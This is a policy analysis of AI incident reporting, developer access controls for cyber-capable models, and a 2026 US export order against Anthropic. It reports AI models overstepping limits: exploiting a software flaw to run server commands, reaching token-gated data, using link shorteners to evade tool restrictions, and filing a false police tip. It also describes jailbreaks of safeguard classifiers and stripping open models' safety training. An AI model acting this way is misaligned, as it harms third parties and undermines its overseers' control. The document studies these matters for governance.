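The false police tip was less harmful. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model filled in a form on a police site and indicated that it might have information about a real murder. Police learned of this only 81 days later, from Anthropic, and found that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to them.

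In this near miss, the spam filter was the safeguard that worked. None of the laws compared here would clearly have required a report. Outsiders also can't tell whether SB 53 covers Haiku, because it is Anthropic's small model and Anthropic doesn't publish its training compute.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or payment, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal. It briefed the White House on the cases involving government sites and notified each agency.

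One such case hardly justifies an emergency report, but a regulator would want to know that a model tends to work around restrictions before someone connects it to a hospital's systems. A periodic summary of near misses would probably be enough.

### Disclosing a capability before anyone uses it

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it closely on what to publish and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

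No one had attacked anything, so the discovery was not an incident under any of the laws described above. A European regulator would normally learn of such a capability from the report a developer sends around the time of release. In California, the finding might appear in a summary of risks from internal use, which large developers send every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The US government learned of it earlier because the two companies chose to tell it.

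The companies say they reported "promptly", but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check. They may have good reasons, since a date could help an attacker work out which model or method was involved. The case therefore shows that companies can report voluntarily, but it doesn't show how quickly they do so.

Anthropic handled an earlier discovery very differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing helped other cryptographers and was of little use to criminals. The December weaknesses, by contrast, are in cryptography people already depend on.

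Cybersecurity has an established procedure for such cases, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher privately tells the software's maker about a flaw, gives it time to write a patch, and then publishes the details. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives the maker 90 days. The threat of publication discourages the maker from ignoring the problem.

This procedure doesn't suit a mathematical weakness well. There's no single maker to notify and no patch to install, because the remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming to finish their move in the first half of 2027, but many organisations will take longer. Publishing the details after 90 days would expose every organisation that hadn't finished. But the details won't stay secret forever, since two companies found weaknesses independently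 and a third could do the same.

There are several proposals for making the reporting of capabilities more reliable. In 2024, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues at IAPS proposed a government-backed coordinator that would receive reports from developers and outside evaluators, judge how urgent they were and pass them to agencies able to prepare defences. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities. Arnold and Llerena would instead broaden the legal duty to report and let regulators adjust it as they learn which events matter.

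An industry agreement is useful for a new jailbreak, which other developers can fix themselves. It isn't enough for a weakness in cryptography or a model that can help design a pathogen, because the defenders are banks, hospitals and public health agencies. A government coordinator could reach them, but it would need a rule about who receives what, especially as an intelligence agency might prefer to exploit a weakness. In the December case the NSA publicly urged the move to post-quantum standards, which is some reassurance. The US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, though nothing in the scheme entitled Britain to that briefing.

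### What incident databases count

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the best-known international count, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It collects news articles and uses AI models to identify incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where harm could plausibly have occurred. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, relies on people to submit published reports, which editors review.

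These databases are useful for finding examples, but their totals largely reflect what journalists hear about and choose to cover. The four Claude intrusions took place between January and July but were not made public until July 30. A chart based on news stories would show a wave of incidents in late summer, after companies had started searching their records. If a country's newspapers wrote less about AI the next year, its total could fall even if its AI systems were no safer.

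An incident rate also requires a denominator, meaning the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong. Anthropic's first review provides one. Six of 141,006 test runs were involved in the three intrusions:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,500

In AISI's tests of Mythos 5, the corresponding rate was 21%.

AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which a model *could* have obtained it. The two figures also cover different kinds of behaviour. They therefore don't show that AISI's tests were thousands of times more dangerous, and a count of incidents alone would be even less informative.

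In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework to make such records easier to compare. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, covering matters such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Using the framework is voluntary, and it can't reveal incidents that companies keep to themselves. Official reports won't make up for this soon, because fewer than 30% of the countries Qiao and colleagues assessed have stable arrangements for them.

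### Objections to mandatory reporting

Companies might report every odd output to protect themselves, which would cause officials to miss the important cases. In aviation, analysts at the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976, screen roughly 100,000 reports a year and alert the authorities to urgent hazards. Most of the reports concern errors and near misses rather than crashes. AI regulators could similarly sort reports by urgency, requiring rapid notice of serious events and periodic summaries of minor ones. Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting developers send a simple notice during an emergency and the details afterwards.

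Legal exposure is a harder problem. California's attorney general announced an investigation of OpenAI after the company disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and a competitor that kept a similar incident secret would have avoided this. Requiring every company to report would reduce the disadvantage of disclosing, but it could also encourage companies not to look for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reporting depends on a company's own risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has an incentive to do it badly or skip it.

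In US aviation, a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty, and NASA removes names before sharing the information. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure gives companies narrower protection by barring litigants from using their mandatory reports as evidence against them. A similar rule for AI would protect the report without excusing the conduct it describes. Removing names would help less because only a few companies train frontier models, and anyone who follows the industry could guess which one was behind an incident such as 700 agents attacking a website.

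A collection of unpatched flaws and dangerous capabilities would also attract spies. China requires makers of network products to report newly discovered vulnerabilities to a ministry within two days, and Western security researchers have worried that state hackers could exploit them before a patch is ready. This risk is a good reason to keep technical details out of the first notice and limit who can read the rest. It doesn't justify telling no one, because the weakness exists whether or not it is reported, and the developer's own systems are also a target.

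## How developers restrict access to dangerous capabilities

A newly found flaw is dangerous until someone fixes it, and until then the developer of the model that found it can limit who else uses the model. A company that runs a model on servers it controls and lets customers send it requests has seven main ways to do this.

| Control | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the model | Keeps everyone outside the company from using it | Defenders can't use it either, and the company's own agents can still cause accidents |
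| Early access for defenders | Lets chosen organisations fix their systems first | Everyone else has to wait |
| Identity checks | Tie each account to a real person or organisation | A vetted user turns dishonest or loses a password |
| Separate versions | Give the public more safeguards than vetted users | Someone gets past the public version's safeguards |
| Sending risky requests to a weaker model | Gives the user a less capable answer instead of a refusal | Harmless work gets the weaker answer too |
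| Monitoring and suspension | Finds misuse and closes the account | The harm may come first |
| Protecting the weights | Stops thieves from copying the model | One theft makes the other six controls useless for that copy |

Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how most of these controls work and how quickly a company can relax them.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to cyber defenders through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and wanted the maintainers of the most important software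 to search it for vulnerabilities first.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose code, if successfully attacked, could cause catastrophic harm, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

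That made roughly 200 recipients. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so the programme had reached at most about one in a thousand.

### Fable and Mythos

On June 9, Anthropic released one model under two names. It made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone and gave Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted.

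The difference lies in classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable, and the user is told. The same happens when they flag suspected distillation by competitors. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that it had set the classifiers strictly enough to catch some harmless requests.

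Before release, nobody found a universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. An outside partner sent Fable harmful cyber requests, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short testing window. Within days of the launch, a jailbreak technique led the US government to issue the export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic aims to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can catch users before they succeed, and has never claimed that it could stop every jailbreak.

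In August, Anthropic began sharing the results of Mythos 5 without giving customers direct access to the model. Customers of Claude Security, a code-scanning product, can have Mythos 5 search their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model. This seems right, though a list of flaws in a company's code would still be valuable to anyone who stole it.

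Anthropic has since loosened the restrictions on the public version. *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) still go to an Opus model. Users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked a further 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic says the model's safeguards are as strong as before.

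It is sensible to let the public version, Fable, find software flaws but not exploit them. However, its users can't confirm a suspected flaw with a working exploit, so they may send software maintainers more false alarms.

### Who can get the less restricted versions

In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had let vetted security workers use weaker models with looser safeguards. The merged programme has three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out their current rules.

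| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main evidence | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity and a description of the work | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Also a record of security testing, such as professional certificates or credit for a published flaw | 75 | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
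| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids or interbank transfers | Organisations | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of work the middle tier doesn't permit | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Every access tier bans extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Approval covers only work on the applicant's own systems, so a security company needs separate permission to work on its clients' systems.

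Many of the rules guard against stolen accounts, because anyone who stole a vetted user's password could use the same model. Access keys must expire within seven days, and from December 15 even the lowest tier requires a login method that resists phishing. The two higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

Anthropic normally keeps all Mythos and Fable traffic for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. For business customers that don't want to leave their data with a supplier, it is introducing a system that stores the data in the customer's own cloud. The system still runs automated checks, but by default it leaves any human review to the customer. That should work for a bank with one dishonest employee, but it is less reassuring if the customer itself is dishonest.

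OpenAI has a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals and organisations can apply, and OpenAI considers their identity, intended use and the risk before it decides. Approved users of GPT-5.5 get fewer refusals on security work. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which, according to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI trained to be more permissive. Individuals who use the most cyber-focused models have to turn on extra account security.

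OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and loosened the restrictions for vetted users, whereas Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public. By the autumn, both companies offered the public a restricted version and checked the identity of anyone who wanted more access, though Anthropic changes the filters around a single model while OpenAI has a separate variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

### Whether defenders have gained from the head start

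Early access helped defenders find flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. This is some of the best evidence for staged access because the same organisation searched much the same program with both models, but Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

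Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The table gives the results it published on May 22, which show how much slower the later steps are.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real and also high or critical | 1,094 |
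| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

About nine in ten of the checked flaws were real, a good rate for an automated search. But maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Across all levels of severity, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, of which 97 (6%) had patches.

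These early figures make patching look worse than it was, because most maintainers were still within the 90 days they usually get to fix a flaw before it is published, and some patch flaws without announcing it. Still, several told Anthropic that they had too few people to keep up, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

Companies that fix their own code can patch vulnerabilities faster. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 of them with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on sale to the public. Some of the benefit credited to restricted models would therefore have been available without them.

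Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing had helped find more than 100,000 flaws by October. Two days later, Anthropic conceded in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Most of the delay comes after flaws are found, so the number found is a poor measure of safety.

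The head start lasts longer against some competitors than others. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 by June, and it did almost as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's longest cyber tasks. Anthropic's lead over its closest rival therefore lasted about two months at most. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

For open-weight models, AISI's estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag, counted from April 7, gives a date between August and November 2026. But Mythos Preview was unusually good for its time, about 7 months ahead of the trend by Epoch AI's estimate. If open models follow the trend, those months have to be added:

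4 + 7 = 11 months, or March 2027

7 + 7 = 14 months, or June 2027

This is a rough calculation, since Epoch AI's estimate of the lead was itself very uncertain.

### Who gets left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. An opinion article in UN Today objects that a private company made this choice without a government mandate or international oversight.

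The US government helps Anthropic review applications for the top tier of access. Anthropic therefore doesn't make the choice alone, but this gives one government influence over who gets protection abroad. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to a set of US organisations, though Anthropic said it was working to add international partners as quickly as possible.

Anthropic also publishes reasons why it might refuse an applicant. It considers the laws where an organisation operates, the risk that somebody diverts the capability, and the risk that a government compels access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police. These precautions are reasonable, but Anthropic could refuse a water company because of national laws that the company can't change. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but again to Anthropic, which can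 also withdraw access at its "sole discretion".

The complaint about smaller states applies mainly to software that only one country uses, such as its tax system or the controls of an old power station. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people in countries with no Glasswing partner.

Glasswing searched open-source maintainers' code whether or not they had access to the model. Anthropic now offers maintainers free scans, and those with a paid account can apply for the lowest tier as individuals. It has donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised $35 million in credits for using Claude. Credits pay for AI work, which can include writing patches, but volunteers still have to review the patches.

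Biologists have had the most trouble with the safeguards. The 5% average for Fable 5 covers all users, most of whom never ask about viruses, but Anthropic sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the weaker model. Later classifiers flagged harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology 85% less often. That helps students and patients, but requests from professional researchers still go to Opus models unless the researcher is admitted to a separate verification programme. Anthropic says it chose broad safeguards to release Fable sooner, and that it plans to narrow them. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges "high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims, and offers a less restricted service to selected institutions.

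Researchers may still lack access after a developer accepts them. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to AI models or computing. Depending on how the terms are read, eight or nine didn't establish a clear path from the award to the intended research unless the university took further action. At one university, a professor with an award of 25 accounts asked the IT department for permission and had received no substantive reply after 18 days. The university, not the developer, caused this delay, and a single case can't show how common such delays are.

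### Stolen weights, open weights and a public alternative

All of these controls depend on the model staying on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Fable's classifiers are separate from the model, so a thief who copied Fable's weights would have Mythos.

Distillation is a slower way to copy some of a model's abilities, but it doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems. Anthropic says competitors do it on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. With Fable 5.1, the company blocked one known technique, in which users edited earlier parts of a conversation to extract the model's reasoning.

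A comparable open-weight model would also let attackers avoid the controls, even if Anthropic's own security were perfect. Such a model's safeguards are cheap to remove. Researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing (cited in Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Anthropic doesn't dispute that its restrictions are temporary, and presents the head start they provide as time for defenders to prepare.

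Toh and Jain propose that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, decide who may use which models. Small models for learning would be open to anyone, even anonymously. More capable models for research and business would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, all use of these models would be recorded, and nobody could publish their weights.

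A regulator would assess each model's capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. It would then assign the model to the highest tier it reached on any of these, so a developer couldn't get a frontier model into the open tier by calling it a teaching aid.

Public criteria would largely answer the complaint that private companies choose who gets protection. But the proposal assigns a tier to a whole model, whereas Anthropic restricts particular uses of a model. Taken literally, the proposal would end public access to Fable, even though the great majority of sessions have nothing to do with hacking or biology. A regulator could avoid this by setting rules for each capability, so that anyone could use Fable to write software but would need a licence to write exploits with it.

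The ban on publishing frontier weights would be harder to enforce, because a developer in another country could ignore it. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body modelled on the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the technical rules of the internet. Those rules are voluntary, and companies follow them because their products wouldn't otherwise work together. A developer that wants to publish its weights has no similar reason to comply.

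## How governments restrict access through export controls

Developers chose the access rules described so far, but in June 2026 the US government imposed one on Anthropic through export control law. Congress wrote that law for goods, software and technical knowledge rather than online services.

### Licences and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports of dual-use items, mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled items, each with its own code. Whether a company needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, the customer and the intended use.

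Under the US "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is, broadly, a company incorporated abroad or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A California company that gives a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a work visa has therefore exported it to India.

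BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or ask for public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China, often before it issued a public rule.

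### Why a hosted model fits badly

A user of a hosted model sends it text and gets text back, while the weights and source code stay on the developer's servers. BIS's advisory opinions have long treated this kind of remote use as a service, not an export. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, this treatment applied only if users could not download the software or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

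The table compares that position with the order Commerce sent Anthropic in June 2026.

| Event | An export on BIS's earlier position? | Licence needed under the June order? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer copies a model's weights to a data centre in France | Yes | Yes |
| A developer gives the weights to an Indian engineer on a work visa in California | Probably | Yes |
| A customer in France asks a hosted model a question | No | Yes |
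| A French tourist in New York does the same | No | Yes |
| A US permanent resident in New York does the same | No | No |

The legal dispute is about the third and fourth rows. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a foreigner's use of a hosted model is not a "release" of its technology, because BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access doesn't count as a release unless it reveals the technology.

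Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by distillation, so access amounts to a slow release. The Harvard analysis counters that a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. This is a strong argument about the text of the rules, but Anthropic's own complaints about industrial-scale distillation support the government's position on the facts.

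*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) also considers treating a model's individual answers as exports. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build equipment for cyberattacks might qualify. The user certainly receives the answer, so there is no doubt about its "release". But most answers contain no such information. To ban all foreign use on this basis, the Commerce Department would have to show that the developer's safeguards can't separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

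In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) power over remote access, which suggests that the House thought existing law did not.

### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration had tried to control the weights themselves, which fit export law much better. It released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the rule controlled the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. An exception let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send weights to any country not under an arms embargo.

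The rule did not cover open-weight models, following the usual exemption for widely available software. Export controls therefore have little effect on these models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally repeal it. Pillsbury, another law firm, noted a year later that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The entry for model weights therefore remained in the regulations, unenforced, in June 2026, when Commerce used other powers to act against Anthropic.

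BIS removed the entry on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same regulation introduced a new licence requirement for companies that export advanced chips to a data centre knowing that it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. This narrows BIS's old position on remote use, but it doesn't treat a question to a chatbot as an export.

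### Eighteen days in June

Within days of the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, security researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that about a day of frantic activity followed.

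At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic, "until further notice", to have a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and its report appears in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

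Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night, including Americans.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, whether other models had the same capability, and who would decide when access could resume.

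On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority.

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

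On June 30, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. At the end of June, only the approved US organisations had access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to its other Project Glasswing partners.

Legion then dropped its lawsuit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. So no judge ruled on whether Commerce had the power it used.

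### What is known about the motive

Both sides agree that the jailbreak report led to the order, but they disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, known flaws. It also said the government had provided only verbal evidence.

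Anthropic later published its own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the order withheld very little from attackers. The results are specific enough for others to check, but they come from the company with the most to gain from them. Outsiders still don't know whether anyone independent validated Amazon's claims.

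The two sides also give different accounts of the hours before the letter. Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. An unnamed official told Axios that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic mentioned no such request in either of its public statements and called the order a misunderstanding. Whether Anthropic refused matters because an emergency order is much easier to justify if the company has already turned down a milder request.

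Some observers suspected that the export order was retaliation against Anthropic. In February and March, after the company sought limits on military uses of its models, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated it a supply-chain risk and banned defence contractors from dealing with it. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

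That ruling is strong evidence of hostility at the Pentagon, but it concerned different measures, and Lutnick runs a different department. Other evidence suggests that retaliation was not the main cause. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and Commerce reversed the order in under three weeks. The government also asked OpenAI to limit a launch the same month. The jailbreak report was probably the trigger. Hostility may have made officials act on the report faster, but no published document shows this.

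### How well the order worked

Lutnick's letter took two models offline within hours, faster than anything else available to the US government would have. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier, created only a voluntary testing scheme. If criminals were using a model to break into hospitals, that speed would be very valuable.

However, the order was very imprecise. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, since a Canadian hospital's security team needs an export licence and an American criminal doesn't. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees could have kept out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick also included Mythos 5, although its users already work without Fable 5's safeguards and gain nothing from a way to bypass them. Defenders lost their best tool while GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws, stayed on sale.

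Lutnick based the order partly on a regulation about the risk that a foreign military-intelligence service will obtain an item. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. But the regulation is about particular countries, such as China and Russia, and the law firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner.

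Lutnick also relied on a section of the 2018 Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technology. The four House members asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, which they believe the Act requires before such controls. That process would have taken far longer than a day. A fair emergency power could postpone it, but the government should then have to present its evidence soon after acting. Lutnick did not commit Commerce to doing so in his letter.

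Anthropic had only weak options for appeal. It could apply for a licence, but the application would go to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. Courts offer limited help because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to argue, as Legion did, that officials exceeded their powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the order's legality remains untested in court and another company could receive the same kind of letter.

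The clearest reduction in risk came from the classifier that Anthropic added to block Amazon's technique. Anthropic trained it with the government's involvement, and researchers from the Commerce Department's testing centre examined it. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic could have trained it without taking the models offline, so the case for the order depends largely on whether the company had really refused to act.

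An official told Axios that the shutdown was also meant to keep the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. Eighteen days is a short time for that, and Commerce has published nothing showing how much stronger they became.

The government also gained influence over future releases. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff and computing power for the government's tests. These commitments may reduce risk more than the new classifier does. But the government obtained them from one company under an order of doubtful legality, and Anthropic's competitors made no equivalent promises in that settlement.

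### What other countries learned

Users outside the United States lost both models overnight, although they had no part in the dispute. Woodward and Rogoyski (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026) note that businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. They estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, which leaves few countries able to replace a withdrawn model with one of their own.

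When the US Commerce Department partially restored access to Mythos 5, it first approved only US organisations, although Project Glasswing also had partners abroad. An American power company could again use the model to search for flaws, while a European one with similar equipment had to wait, even if Anthropic had already vetted it. The original order had not exempted allies either.

The practical harm so far appears limited. Woodward and Rogoyski say the security risk lies mostly in the future, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A hospital can fix those without a frontier model. The risk grows as defenders come to rely on such models in their daily work, since a sudden shutdown would then stop that work.

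The order also exposed a weakness in agreements with developers. A foreign government can negotiate access with Anthropic, but Anthropic has to obey US law, and under the June order it could not exempt even its own foreign staff. A developer's promise of continued access therefore depends on the US government continuing to allow it.

### China's hold on its own models

Chinese open-weight models are the obvious alternative to US models. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that every discretionary intervention by Washington makes the Chinese models more attractive. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer's government decides.

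Kimi K3, an alternative to the strongest closed models, is weaker than they are, at least for cyber work. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, announced it on July 16, 2026, and planned to release its weights by July 27. In a joint British and American assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski summarise, Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. On 41 tasks based on flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe kind of exploit, which the best closed models achieved on about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than these figures suggest.

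China could restrict such releases if it chose to. The Cairo Review lists the government's means of influence over AI companies, including security reviews, compulsory filing, control over computing power and informal guidance. China also has a catalogue of technologies whose export it restricts. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. It could also add model weights.

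Beijing has so far had reasons not to restrict open releases. Chinese developers depend on open research networks, on foreign users, and on engineers who might leave a company under tight state control. The State Council's AI Plus policy also promotes open-source AI. Moonshot AI's plans for Kimi K3 suggest that officials were still tolerating open releases by a leading developer in the summer of 2026. That could change if a Chinese model matched Mythos 5's hacking ability, because Beijing would then worry about its adversaries as Washington did in June.

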